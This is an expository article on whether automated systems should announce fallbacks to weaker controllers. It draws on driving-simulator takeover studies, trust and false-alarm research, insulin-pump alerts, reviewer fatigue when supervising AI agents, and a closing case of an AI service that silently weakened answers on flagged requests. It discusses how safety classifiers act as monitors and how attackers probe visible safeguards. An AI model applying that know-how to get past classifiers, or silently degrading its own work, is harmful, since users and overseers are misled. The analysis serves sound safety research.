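Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures*, used this measure in an experiment with 20 volunteers. The simulated car drove round a tight bend at 8 m/s (18 mph) until the researchers added a constant error to its rate of turning. The largest error would have taken the car off the road in 2.2 s and the smallest in almost 20 s. Volunteers took over by pulling a paddle behind the steering wheel. Their average response followed a straight line:

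time to lane crossing at takeover ≈ 0.33 + 0.36 × time to lane crossing at failure (in seconds)

The table applies this line to the four failures that each volunteer met repeatedly.

| Time to lane crossing at failure | Average time to take over | Time left at takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 s | 1.1 s | 1.1 s |
| 4.7 s | 2.7 s | 2.0 s |
| 7.1 s | 4.2 s | 2.9 s |
| 9.6 s | 5.8 s | 3.8 s |

Drivers took over later when the failure was gentle, but they still had more time left. Mole and colleagues suggest that drivers add up the visible error over time, so a small error would take longer to prompt a response than a large one. Monitors that accumulate prediction errors, such as CUSUM, are slow to detect small changes for the same reason.

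An alert at the moment of failure could save a driver several seconds in the gentlest case, when there is plenty of time anyway. In the most abrupt case, it could save only a few tenths of a second, because the driver notices within about a second without it. Those tenths could still matter, since the driver then has only about another second before leaving the road. This is consistent with Alambeigi and McDonald's finding that the lack of an alert was dangerous in critical situations even though the average delay was small.

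Averages also don't show the slow responses, which are the ones most likely to end in a crash. In Mole and colleagues' model, 61% of the variation came from differences between responses by the same person and 35% from differences between people, so a driver who is usually quick can still sometimes be slow. They also cite earlier research in which conditions that barely changed the typical takeover time had a much larger effect on the slowest responses. An alert might have a similar effect, but their experiment didn't include one.

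The model predicted how often drivers would take over too late, defined as with less than half a second left. For a failure that would take the car off the road in 2 s, the prediction was 1.3% for drivers who were only watching the road and 4.4% for drivers who were also listening for certain letters in a stream of spoken ones. If surprise added one second to the response, the car would leave its lane in more than 75% of failures on the two British bends. This last figure applies results from a simulator driven at 18 mph to roads at 60 and 70 mph, and the extra second comes from other research.

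### Displays that let the driver find the failure

A system that has missed a hazard can still show the driver what it has detected and leave the driver to spot what is missing. In *From Awareness to Intent*, a study from the 2026 CHI conference on human–computer interaction, Wang, Yan and colleagues tested this idea with 48 drivers in a simulated city. A head-up display overlaid the view of the road with boxes around the objects the car had detected, the car's planned path, or both. A control group had no display.

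Each driver met six failures without an alert. In one example, a pedestrian stepped out from behind a parked vehicle. The car carried on as if the hazard were not there, so the display either showed no box around the pedestrian or showed a planned path that ran through them. Drivers took over in 186 of the 218 cases in the analysis.

None of the displays had a statistically significant direct effect on whether drivers took over (p = 0.2). This is weak evidence that the displays do not work, since only 12 drivers used each version and the study had a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. Lighting and the type of hazard mattered more. Drivers took over about 0.6 s later at night than by day, and about 1.1 s earlier when the hazard was in plain view than when it was hidden at first.

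The boxes did raise drivers' ratings of their own situation awareness (their grasp of what was around them and what would happen next). Drivers who saw only the boxes gave higher ratings than those who saw the boxes and the planned path, possibly because the fuller display was too cluttered. Drivers who rated their awareness higher were also more likely to take over. Wang and colleagues infer that the displays helped indirectly, by making drivers more aware.

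The inference is plausible but weakly supported. Drivers filled in the questionnaire after each event, knowing how it had ended, and someone who had just avoided a pedestrian may have felt more aware for that reason. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that knowing the outcome can affect such ratings. Their paper is also inconsistent about the night drives, reporting lower awareness in the results and higher awareness in the discussion. The simulator paused as soon as a driver steered or braked, so a takeover counted as successful regardless of how the driver would have handled the car afterwards.

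A display of this kind might also be useful during a fallback. If the baseline controller cannot steer around debris, the display would show the planned path running straight into it, and a driver who was looking would see the problem without an alert.

### Expectation, realism and sample size

Volunteers in these experiments usually know that something will go wrong. Louw and colleagues told their volunteers in writing that the automation would fail without warning, and gave them 12 failures in about 24 minutes of automated driving. Average takeover time fell from 2.21 s for the first failure of a set to 1.57 s for the third. Mole and colleagues' volunteers went through 192 trials, each with a steering error. A driver who experiences one failure a year will probably respond more slowly than these volunteers did, so these experiments may make silent failures look safer than they are.

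The experimental conditions also favour the alerts. The alerts are nearly always correct, and the volunteers have just learned what they mean and haven't had time to tire of them. In everyday use, drivers might respond less readily after months of false alarms, which would reduce the alerts' benefit.

These influences are strong enough to make comparisons between experiments misleading. Louw and colleagues cite a review of 93 studies in which drivers took an average of 2.54 s to take over when they had no other task, and 3.12 s when they had one that occupied their eyes and hands. The car had requested most of those takeovers, yet they took longer than the 1.5 to 2.2 s that Louw and colleagues found without an alert. The requests are unlikely to have slowed the drivers down. Louw and colleagues suggest that their own volunteers were anticipating the failures, and drivers in the other studies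 may also have had more time to respond. Only comparisons within one experiment, such as Alambeigi and McDonald's, can isolate the effect of the alert.

Simulators can distort the results in either direction. A simulated crash hurts nobody, so volunteers may take less care than they would on a road. But Mole and colleagues' simulator did not move or make vehicle sounds, which removed two cues that might have revealed the failure sooner. Bazilinskyy, Heikoop and colleagues report in *How should drivers' use of Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) be assessed?* that earlier research found faster responses on real roads than in simulators.

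In their own experiment, eight professional driving assessors rode through Dutch traffic jams in a car with a Level 3 system simulated by a hidden driver. The assessors took control 43 times without a takeover request. They had been told to monitor the system and take over whenever they thought it necessary, so ordinary drivers might do this less often. The result still shows that things other than a takeover request can prompt a driver to act, even at Level 3.

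The samples are also small, and the participants are often young, with an average age of about 25 in Mole and colleagues' experiment and 28 in Wang and colleagues'. With 18 or 20 people, serious outcomes hardly ever occur. Witt and colleagues recorded no crashes, and Mole and colleagues' volunteers left the road in only 0.25% of trials. Researchers therefore rely on substitutes such as time to collision, but it is uncertain how much a change in these affects the number of real crashes.

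### Do the results apply to a fallback?

The automation in these experiments stops working, so an alert that prompts an earlier response will nearly always look beneficial. In the decision rule, this is evidence about q, the chance that an informed driver prevents a loss. The experiments provide little evidence about r, because the driver never gets to take over from a baseline controller that was coping. The standard design is therefore biased towards disclosure.

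None of these experiments has a baseline controller take over and drive adequately while only some drivers are told. *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes* (Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues, 2026) comes closest. In its simulator, a Level 3 car followed another vehicle at about 36 mph. After two to four minutes it began to follow too closely, aiming for a gap of 3.5 s instead of the more than 7 s it had kept before. The car's operation was degraded, but it stayed in control and tried to hold the shorter gap if the driver did nothing.

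When the time to collision dropped below 5 s, the screen showed "Warning: Please Brake" in half the drives and nothing in the others. Each driver drove with and without the warning in both light and heavy traffic, in an order that varied between drivers. Fifty of the 72 volunteers completed usable sessions. The paper analyses their trust in the car, not their driving, so it does not establish whether the warning made them safer.

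Even the driving results would apply imperfectly to fallback announcements, because the warning told drivers to brake, whereas an announcement could simply tell them that the car had switched to a controller that follows more closely. The shorter gap was also an artificial fault, while engineers choose a baseline controller because they expect it to be safe. But the basic design suits the question, because the car behaves identically with and without the warning and remains under automatic control.

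Mole and colleagues found that drivers took longer to notice gentler failures. During a fallback, a baseline controller that holds the lane well produces no drift, so a driver who heard no announcement would probably notice nothing until the controller met something it could not handle. The driver would then face an abrupt failure, with perhaps a second or two to respond. A driver who had heard about the switch half a minute earlier might already be watching the road. None of these experiments tests a warning that comes so far ahead of the need to act.

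An experiment could test the effect of a warning by having a baseline controller take over in every drive and telling half the drivers about the switch. In most drives nothing else would happen, and in a few there would be debris on the road. The researchers would count both the crashes informed drivers avoided and the crashes they caused by taking control needlessly.

Such an experiment would have to be very large. In the earlier roadworks example, with debris in 10% of fallbacks, drivers would crash in 5% of fallbacks without an announcement and 3% with one, ignoring any crashes the announcement itself causes. Researchers would need about 1,500 drives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level. Putting debris in every drive would reduce that to about 90 per group, but each person could drive only once, because they would expect debris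 the next time.

Putting debris in every drive would also remove the cases in which the baseline controller needed no help, so the experiment could not measure needless interventions, which are even rarer. With r at 0.005, as in the same example, 1,500 announced fallbacks would produce only seven or eight losses caused by the driver.

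## Experiments on trust and on monitoring

An announcement can affect a driver after the fallback is over. The driver may watch the road more closely for the rest of the trip or stop using the system altogether, and takeover times don't measure either effect. Psychologists study these effects by measuring how much people trust an automated system and how closely they monitor it. This takes fewer volunteers than counting crashes, because every driver in an experiment provides data on trust and gaze, even without a crash.

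### How researchers measure trust

*The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019) uses a common definition of trust as the attitude that a system will help someone achieve a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. Researchers can't observe this attitude directly, so they infer it from questionnaires, gaze and people's willingness to use the system.

In a trust questionnaire, volunteers typically rate statements such as "I would feel safe in an automated vehicle" from 1 to 7. Li (2025), in *Effect of Reliability, Its Framing, and Error Bias on Trust*, calls a standardised questionnaire the most direct way to measure trust. But volunteers have to stop what they are doing to answer it, and they may report more or less trust than their behaviour suggests.

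Researchers can track a driver's eyes without interrupting the drive. Insurance Journal (2016) described a simulator study by Sebastian Hergeth and his team in which drivers who trusted the automation more looked at their surroundings less often. But gaze is an ambiguous measure, because a driver may look away out of boredom or stare at the road while thinking about something else. Li also doubts that measures such as eye movements, pupil size and skin response remain valid over long periods with repeated events.

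Willingness to use the system can mean what people say they would do, such as letting the car drive when they are tired, or what they do, such as taking back control or putting down a book.

None of these measures shows by itself whether trust is calibrated. A score of 5 out of 7 may be too high for one car and too low for another, so researchers also need to know what the car can do. Suppose the neural network in the opening example can handle 99% of obstacles and the simple controller only 60%, while the driver believes the car can handle 95%. The driver underestimates the car by 4 percentage points before the fallback and overestimates it by 35 during a silent fallback. If an announcement lowers the driver's estimate to 70%, the error shrinks to 10 points. This sharp fall in trust is a good result because the car's ability has fallen too.

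The announcement would do harm if the driver's estimate stayed at 70% after the network resumed steering. The driver would then underestimate the car by 29 percentage points and might stop using a system that works well, so drivers need to know when the fallback ends as well as when it begins.

### Trust after a reported failure

Kraus and colleagues measured trust repeatedly during simulated motorway drives. In their first study, about half of the 31 participants experienced a malfunction, during which the car gave a visual and audible signal, switched on its indicator, slowed and stopped at the side of the road. This was a disclosed fallback to a safe stop, one of the few in these experiments that the automation carried out itself.

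In a second study, with 47 people, some volunteers learned beforehand that glare and reflections from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and cause such a stop. They also experienced one in practice. The table shows average trust, on a scale from 1 to 7, in the groups that had a malfunction.

| | Before the malfunction | Just after it | After more automated driving |
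|---|---|---|---|
| First study, no explanation of the cause | 5.69 | 5.06 | 5.74 |
| Second study, no explanation of the cause | 5.60 | 5.13 | 5.55 |
| Second study, cause explained in advance | 5.75 | 5.67 | 5.83 |

Trust fell after the malfunction and soon recovered. Among the drivers who knew the cause in advance, the drop was small and not statistically significant. Each of the second study's malfunction groups had only 11 or 12 people, so the benefit of the explanation is uncertain. The explanation also did not significantly lower trust before the drive, which should reassure manufacturers who worry about mentioning their systems' weaknesses.

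It is harder to judge whether trust should have recovered so quickly. If glare caused the stop and has since passed, a driver has reason to trust the car again, but should still be wary the next time the sun is low. A general trust score can't distinguish a driver who has learned this from one who has forgotten the stop.

Takeover requests had a less uniform effect. In the first study, trust dipped after the first request and recovered, but after the second it was still falling when the measurements ended. Among drivers who had no malfunction, trust fell from 5.72 to 5.02. Repeated requests may therefore reduce trust for longer than a single one, although the study ended too soon to show how long.

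Every malfunction in the two studies above came with a signal. Fu, Hyde and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the Effects of Failure Alerts on Transitions of Control*, tested what happens without one. Volunteers in a full-size car in a simulator experienced two failures. The first was either mild or severe. The second required the driver to take over at once, and the system either detected the failure and sounded an alert or failed silently.

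In *Human operator-autonomous vehicle interactions with system bias and transitions of control*, Fu (2019) reports that drivers' trust changed significantly over time and between two failures. The severity of the first failure did not affect how well drivers handled the second. Drivers who received an alarm both times managed the takeover, and performance differed significantly between drivers with and without an alarm. As in most takeover experiments, no baseline controller took over after the failure.

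The car remained under automatic control in the tailgating experiment by Correa-Jullian and colleagues. After each drive, volunteers rated how well they understood the system, how much they agreed with its decisions and how trustworthy it was. The average rating was 4.66 out of 7 after drives with a warning and 3.90 after drives without one, although the automation made the same mistake in both.

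This is not necessarily overtrust, even though the car was no safer with the warning. Part of the score concerned understanding, which a warning can improve, and a car that reports its faults deserves more trust than one that doesn't. A questionnaire that separated trust in the car's driving from trust in its warnings would help settle the question.

Volunteers' trust fell over the session. The share who agreed that they would feel safe in an automated vehicle dropped from 74% to 28%, and they also became less confident that they could do other things instead of monitoring the road. They had experienced a failure in each of four drives of about five minutes. Their caution suited the simulated car, but it would be excessive for a car that failed once a year.

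A reported failure can also reduce trust more than a silent one. *Understanding drivers' trust after software malfunctions and cyber intrusions of digital displays* (Payre, 2022) describes a simulator study in which 38 drivers each experienced a silent fault, where the turn signals did not appear on the car's displays, and a ransomware attack that took over the screen. Trust fell particularly after the ransomware, and drivers more often took control and stopped what they were doing. They steered worse when they took over after either fault.

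Ransomware is much more alarming than a missing turn signal, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of disclosure. It does show that a message can prompt people to take over even when the automation is still driving. A designer should therefore word a notice such as "basic steering is active" so that drivers don't mistake it for a warning that the car has been hacked.

### Displays of reliability

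Hopkins (2019), in *Human Automation Coordination*, compared a takeover request with a reliability display in a driving simulator at the University of Toronto. In some drives, a takeover request came 6 seconds before the automation failed. In others, a display continuously showed the automation's reliability. In a third condition, drivers had neither. Some failures were predictable because something outside the car suggested they might occur, while others came without such a cue.

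Drivers put their hands on the wheel sooner and understood the situation better when the failure was predictable. In those failures, they appeared to take over sooner and more smoothly with the reliability display than with the takeover request. Both displays improved takeovers compared with no display.

This is probably because a falling reading gave drivers a reason to look for the cause, and in the predictable failures they could find one. A display may help less when nothing outside the car explains the change.

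The two displays also gave drivers different amounts of warning. The request came 6 seconds ahead, while a falling reading on the continuous display could prompt a driver to prepare 20 seconds ahead. Some of the benefit may therefore have come from earlier notice rather than the continuous format. An early message that the car had switched to its baseline controller might help about as much.

Kraus and colleagues cite several earlier experiments on decision aids and cars in which continuous information about reliability helped people reach an appropriate level of trust. Such information does not always help, however, because even a correct prediction of failure is of little use to someone who cannot tell what to do about it. In *Predicted Failure Alerting In A Supervisory Control Task*, people supervising an automated planner received alerts that it was likely to fail. The alerts sometimes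 changed their decisions but did not consistently improve their performance.

In the head-up display experiment by Wang and colleagues, drivers' awareness increased most when the display drew boxes around detected objects, and their trust increased most when it showed what the car intended to do. During a fallback, awareness would be more valuable than trust, because a driver who sees a planned path displayed with no sign of uncertainty may trust a controller that cannot follow it safely, unless the driver also notices the obstacle in the way.

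Any such display takes some attention from the road. A driver who checks it for half a second every 10 seconds spends only 5% of the time looking at it, but a car travelling at 20 m/s covers 10 m during each check. Placing the display near the driver's line of sight reduces this distraction, and a sound or vibration when the reading falls would let the driver check less often. The driver also has to interpret the reading and decide whether to act, which is extra work even if the eyes barely move.

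The display's usefulness also depends on the monitor's accuracy. In a simulator, researchers know when the failure will come and can lower the reading beforehand. On the road, a monitor with as many false alarms as *TRIM* would often lower the reading when no failure was coming, and drivers might learn to ignore it.

### What false alarms do

The fear that drivers will learn to ignore alerts is often called the "cry wolf" problem. DEKRA's *Great Need for Research into Human Takeover from Automated Driving* (2024) reports a test of a first false alarm on a track in Germany. DEKRA, a vehicle-inspection company, and the Technical University of Dresden recruited 49 people for a 40-minute ride in a car that seemed to drive itself at Level 3. A safety driver hidden behind a partition was steering it with a joystick.

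After several uneventful laps, some volunteers received a takeover request with no apparent cause, while others received one explained by a "sensor malfunction" warning. A few minutes later, the car drifted slowly into the oncoming lane without warning. Throughout the ride, volunteers could read or answer email, as Level 3 allows.

Trust fell overall but, surprisingly, not significantly more after an unfounded request than after an understandable one. Both kinds of request made drivers watch the traffic more. The share of time that drivers spent looking at the road and the car's controls rose from 35% to about 44% after the unfounded request and to 54% after the drift.

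The effect of one false alarm doesn't show what many would do. It may even have usefully reminded people that the car was imperfect, but that wasn't enough to make anyone correct the drift in time. Six people took over a little late but kept the car from leaving its lane completely, and 40 reacted too late or not at all. After the earlier takeover request, people had taken an average of 5.1 seconds to get their hands on the wheel.

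The cry-wolf effect did appear in an aviation experiment, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*. Student pilots performed a tracking task that stood in for flying while a cockpit display alerted them to possible conflicts with other aircraft. As the alerts became more error-prone, the pilots complied with them less often but tracked better, presumably because they gave the alerts less attention. Ignoring alerts was therefore partly sensible, but it would have been a mistake whenever an alert was true.

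In *Comparing the Effects of False Alarms and Misses on Humans' Trust*, a driving simulator study, Azevedo-Sa, Jayaraman and colleagues (2020) found that misses damaged trust more than false alarms did, and that the difference was greater on risky roads. A driver can ignore an unnecessary alarm but has to intervene when the system misses an obstacle. Staying silent about fallbacks to preserve drivers' trust could likewise damage it if they find out later.

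But losing trust may make a driver safer. In a simulator experiment with 48 drivers, an automatic emergency braking system either missed some hazards, worked perfectly, or braked for hazards that weren't there. Drivers were more vigilant when the system was less sensitive, and they performed better in a later failure that could have been fatal. Fu reports the same pattern in her dissertation, and also that drivers performed worse in such events when the car did more of the driving. Announcing a fallback might make drivers more vigilant too, without the danger of making the car miss hazards.

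### Drivers who watch the road and still don't act

People who argue for an alert usually assume that a driver who looks at a hazard will respond to it. Researchers at Volvo Cars tested this in three test-track experiments, published in 2018, with 106 of the company's employees. A car with highly reliable automation followed another car at up to 70 km/h for 30 minutes. The leading car then swerved around a stationary obstacle, leaving the driver of the automated car about 3 seconds to respond.

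In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise and no reminders, and the car braked by itself. Eleven looked away from the road for more than 8 seconds at a time. One looked away for almost 40 seconds, and another was asleep when the car reached the obstacle.

The other two experiments, with 76 drivers in total, added reminders. In the second, a message appeared if the driver looked away for more than 3.4 seconds at a time or had mostly looked away for 12 seconds, and the car slowed gently if the inattention continued. Nobody in that experiment looked away for longer than 8 seconds. In the third, half of the 60 drivers also had to keep their hands on the wheel. All 60 had received half an hour of training, which included a warning that the car would not detect objects on the road.

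This time the car did not brake for the obstacle, which was either a garbage bag or an inflatable car. Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit it. The five who crashed in the second experiment had their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. In the third, nine of the 30 drivers with hands-on-wheel reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

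Most drivers who crashed in the third experiment said they had realised too late that they needed to act. Several said they had trusted the car to deal with the obstacle. Drivers who crashed in the last two experiments rated their trust at 6.2 on average on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 3.8 for those who avoided the obstacle. They gave these ratings after the event, so the outcome may have influenced the ratings, but the gap is large and fits what the drivers said.

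Attention still mattered. In the third experiment, 38% of the drivers who crashed had looked away at some point in the last five seconds, compared with 7% of the others. The closed track and the presence of test leaders in the car may also have encouraged some drivers to do nothing. Some said afterwards that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous.

Even so, telling drivers to watch the road is evidently not enough. They also needed to know, at that moment, that the car would not avoid the obstacle. Most had learned this in a classroom days earlier, but they seem to have given more weight to half an hour of flawless driving. An announcement that the baseline controller cannot steer around obstacles would tell drivers this closer to when they need it. The experiments did not test such a message, so some drivers might read it, watch the obstacle approach and still expect the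 car to act.

### People who supervise AI agents

People who review AI agents' actions face a similar problem. In an agent, a language model plans and carries out a task in several steps, such as changing a program's code and running it. Many agents ask the user to approve some of these steps, so one task can produce a long series of requests.

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that users develop "approval fatigue" and stop paying close attention to what they approve. They draw on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge, who pointed out in 1983 that automation erodes the skills and awareness people need when it fails. A programmer who no longer writes code may gradually lose the ability to spot an agent's mistakes. The agent's developers may make this worse if they treat each approval as a sign of good work, since a tired reviewer's approvals would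 train the agent to produce plans that are easy to skim.

The argument is plausible, but Mitchell and colleagues did not run their own experiment. They rely on decades of research on other automation, newer studies of AI users, and programmers' accounts of how dull supervising an agent is. They also cite evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay is quite different from reviewing an agent's actions.

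They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns a page for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise, often while the task is still running. This shows that reviewing an agent's actions is harder, but only measurements over time could settle whether reviewers can learn to do it.

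Mitchell and colleagues propose some useful measurements. An organisation could check whether reviewers spend less and less time on each request while approving just as many. It could also plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the reviewers catch. The second test is more convincing because reviewers may speed up through experience as well as fatigue. If a reviewer caught 18 of 20 planted errors in the first month and 9 of 20 in the sixth, experience would be a poor explanation for the decline. The same test could show whether reviewers still notice a fallback message when it arrives among dozens of routine requests.

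Evidence is also scarcest where mistakes would do the most damage. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues reviewed 185 sources on agents that help run computer networks and cloud services in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026). They found comparatively strong evidence for agents that retrieve information or diagnose faults, but much less for agents that change a network's configuration or act in a continuous loop. Mitchell and colleagues call for research on how reviewers' abilities decline in different workplaces, and long-term studies of the people who supervise deployed agents seem to be lacking.

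## Insulin pumps and language models in everyday use

People who wear an automated insulin pump live with its alerts for years, while volunteers in an experiment see a few in an afternoon. Some AI chat services now also tell users when a weaker model has answered in place of the one they chose. Experience with both products shows that once announcements are routine, people sometimes ignore them, complain about them or stop using the product. However, it does not provide a controlled comparison of telling people and not telling them.

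### How an insulin pump falls back

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to inject it or wear a pump. In automated insulin delivery, a sensor under the skin measures glucose every one to five minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump's dose to keep glucose in a target range. Most systems are "hybrid", which means the algorithm controls the steady background dose (basal insulin) and the user requests extra insulin for meals. Too much insulin can make a person confused or unconscious, while too little causes harm more slowly, over hours or days.

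Most of these algorithms are not learned components. *Benefits and Challenges of Current Closed-Loop Technologies* lists a classical feedback formula as the controller for Medtronic's MiniMed 670G. The formula responds to how far glucose is from the target, how long it has been off target and how fast it is changing. The later MiniMed 780G adds fuzzy logic, a set of hand-written rules with gradual boundaries. Two competing systems, Control-IQ and CamAPS FX, predict future glucose levels and choose a dose accordingly. Some systems adapt to the wearer. The 670G, for example, bases its dosing on the insulin used over the previous two to six days. This is very different from fitting a neural network to a large dataset, so the pumps offer evidence about how people live with alerts but very little about how well a monitor can judge a learned system.

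The baseline controller in an insulin pump simply delivers a programmed amount of insulin each hour, without adjusting it to the sensor's readings. According to *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner for Detecting Basal Rate Inaccuracies*, every existing closed-loop system reverts to this basal rate, preset by the user, if the system fails.

The 670G leaves automatic mode in two steps. It first delivers a fixed dose for up to an hour and a half, in a mode named Safe Basal. If the problem persists, the pump leaves automatic mode and the user has to manage the dose. This sequence can start when sensor data is lost or when the controller has been at its limit for too long. *Fast Acting Insulin Aspart Compared with Insulin Aspart*, a trial of two insulins in the 670G, gives the limits as four hours at the maximum automatic dose and two and a half hours at the minimum. After four hours at the maximum,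 the controller may be acting on a faulty reading, or the insulin may not be reaching the body. The pump also left automatic mode when glucose stayed above 300 mg/dL for an hour or above 250 mg/dL for three hours.

The trial recorded 1,194 exits. About 30% followed high glucose, 28% followed one of the limits on the automatic dose, and users caused 15% by turning automatic mode off or suspending the pump. The researchers could not identify the reason for the rest.

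Some alerts come before the pump switches to manual mode. The older sensors needed regular calibration with a finger-prick blood test, and the pump prompted the user when one was due. If nobody supplied a reading before the time allowed in Safe Basal ran out, the pump switched to manual mode. The prompt therefore worked like a takeover request with a long deadline. Other alerts report low or high glucose, a lost connection, a blocked tube or an empty reservoir, and most of these are unrelated to a fallback.

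The preset rate is adequate only if someone has set it well. Basal insulin makes up roughly 30% to 50% of the daily total, and *Toward a Personalized Basal Tuner* warns that a badly set rate can leave a person with persistently low or high glucose. Insulin needs also change from day to day in ways a fixed program cannot follow. A pump without reliable sensor data can no longer cut the dose if glucose falls, but the person using it may go to bed expecting that it will. All three premises of the case for disclosure hold here, provided the alert wakes the person.

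### Exits, alarms and people who give up

Exits from automatic mode have become much rarer since the 670G, the first commercially approved hybrid system. *One-year experience of hybrid closed-loop system in children and adolescents* reports on children who had just started using the 670G. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* reports the main trial of the algorithm later used in Medtronic's 780G, and *Real-World Performance of the MiniMed™ 780G System* covers 4,120 early users of that pump. *Glycemic Outcomes During Early Use of the MiniMed™ 780G* (Cordero, Dai and colleagues, 2023) covers 36,303 people who used the 780G with a newer sensor.

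| System and users | Average exits per week |
|---|---|
| 670G, children, first two weeks | 8.4 |
| 670G, same children, by the third month | 4.2 |
| Advanced algorithm, adolescents and adults in the trial | 1.2 |
| 780G, 4,120 early users | 0.9 |
| 780G with newer sensor, 36,303 users | about 0.7 |

The rows describe different people, and children have more exits than adults, so the table makes the improvement look larger than it is. However, *New closed-loop insulin systems* describes a trial that compared the 670G directly with its successor in adolescents and young adults. The successor also did better there, with fewer system alerts and more time in the target glucose range, without more time at low glucose.

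Medtronic made these announcements rarer by removing causes of the fallback. In the trial of the advanced algorithm, a missing calibration caused about a quarter of the fallbacks. The newer sensor needs no calibration, which should have eliminated that cause. Its users also pricked their fingers only about once a day, compared with three or four times before. Hiding the alert would have spared users the same interruption but left them on the preset rate without knowing it.

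About a quarter of the exits in that trial happened overnight, or roughly one every three weeks per person. Among the early 780G users, the system started fewer than half of the exits, and the users started the rest.

Alarms overall are far more frequent than exits. For *The Emotional Burden and Behavioral Impacts of Alarms and Alerts*, Everett, Shaw and colleagues (2026) surveyed 838 adults with type 1 diabetes at one large health system. They compared people who used only a glucose sensor, people who ran a sensor and pump manually, and people whose pump ran automatically on most days.

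| | Sensor only | Manual pump | Automated pump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarms several times a day | 32% | 35% | 49% |
| Often or always find alarms annoying | 28% | 37% | 41% |
| Often or always ignore alarms | 20% | 27% | 37% |
| Often or always overcorrect low glucose after an alert | 26% | 33% | 34% |
| Often or always find alarms helpful | 54% | 58% | 60% |

If "several times a day" means three, that is 21 alarms a week. The 780G itself started an exit only 0.4 times a week, so about one alarm in 50 would report a fallback. This is only a rough guide, because the two numbers come from different groups of people and the survey covered several makes of pump. It suggests that the value of announcing a fallback depends on what other alerts sound similar. Even if fallback alerts were always accurate, warnings about a loose sensor could still draw the user's attention away from them.

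The overcorrections are informative because the driving experiments provided so little evidence about r, the chance that an intervention causes a loss. A person who hears a low-glucose alarm and eats may not know that the pump has already cut the insulin, and their glucose then climbs too high. This resembles a driver taking the wheel from a controller that was working adequately. But the respondents were reporting their own behaviour in general, and only 18% of the people invited replied. People with automated pumps may also differ from the others in ways that adjusting for age, gender and years with diabetes does not remove.

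Even so, most of the same people found the alarms helpful, and the small differences between groups on that question could be due to chance. About two thirds of people with automated pumps often or always regarded alarms as an important safety feature.

Many users of the early system stopped using its automation. *Closed-loop systems* reports that 33% of adults with the 670G had stopped after 12 months, and 30% of children after six. The main reasons included sensor-error alerts, too many alarms and the work of calibration. Results varied between clinics. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* describes a group in which 10 of 71 children stopped, but the time spent in automatic mode fell from 78% at four weeks to 63% at six months. Once a person turns the automation off, the pump no longer falls back, because it always runs in what was the backup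 mode.

Later devices do better. Cordero and colleagues found that people spent over 90% of the time in automatic mode, although many of the authors work for Medtronic, and the analysis left out anyone with fewer than 10 days of sensor data. In *Real‐World Effectiveness and Safety of a Tubeless Automated Insulin Delivery System*, only 4 of 80 children stopped using the device within six months, mainly because they had trouble accepting it. The newer pumps differ from the 670G in comfort, accuracy and workload as well as alarms, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from fewer announcements.

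### What Claude Fable 5 did at launch

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a large language model, on 9 June 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic gives only to vetted partners because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the public version adds classifiers, which are automated checks for risky topics. When one of them flags a request in the app, Claude Opus 4.8, an older and less capable model, answers instead, and the app notifies the user.

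In this arrangement, the classifier is the monitor and Opus is the baseline controller. The trigger is unusual because the classifier does not detect failures. Fable may be able to answer the request, but Anthropic switches to a weaker model because it does not want to offer that much ability to anyone who asks.

Anthropic treated one group of requests differently. The card it published at launch, which Willison (2026) quotes at length, described limits on help with developing frontier language models, the most capable ones. The limits covered work such as building pretraining pipelines, setting up infrastructure to train a model across many machines, and designing specialised chips. Anthropic wrote that these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and that Fable would not fall back to another model for these requests.

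Fable would answer such requests itself, but less effectively. The card named three methods for this. Prompt modification changes the text the model receives. A steering vector is a pattern that engineers add to the model's internal activity to push its behaviour in a chosen direction. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning retrains a small number of weights, and the service could apply these changes only when needed.

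| Topic of the flagged request | At launch on 9 June | After the change later that week |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Biology and chemistry | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |
| Attempts to copy the model's abilities from its output | Visible intervention | Visible intervention |
| Developing frontier language models | Weakened answer from Fable, no notice | Visible fallback to Opus 4.8 |

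With the hidden safeguard, the service deliberately degraded its own operation and did not disclose it. This was not strictly a silent fallback, because no other component took over. The effect on the user is similar, though, because the screen looks normal and the answer is worse than it appears.

Engadget's *Anthropic backtracks on policy that 'sabotaged' researchers' work* reported that Fable quietly rerouted requests to a lesser model and that the documentation did not disclose this. The launch card contradicts both claims. It ruled out a switch to another model and described the restriction in one paragraph of its 319 pages. Anthropic replaced the passage on 11 June, and the current text describes only the visible version, so readers who check the card today may also be misled.

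### Anthropic's reasons and the researchers' objections

Anthropic had to defend restricting this kind of work and, separately, hiding the restriction. It argued in the card for the restriction on the grounds that Fable could speed up other developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards. Its terms of service already banned using Claude to develop competing models, but a ban has little effect on people willing to break it.

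Anthropic gave its reason for hiding the safeguard along with its apology. In a statement that Willison reproduced on 11 June, the company said that people can probe a visible safeguard, so it has to be robust, which takes time. It said it could target an invisible one more narrowly and release it quickly with very few false positives.

Hiding the fallback lets the classifier stay narrow, because attackers can learn from repeated attempts. If a notice shows them which wordings get past it, the developer also has to flag a wide range of similar requests, most of them from people doing something harmless.

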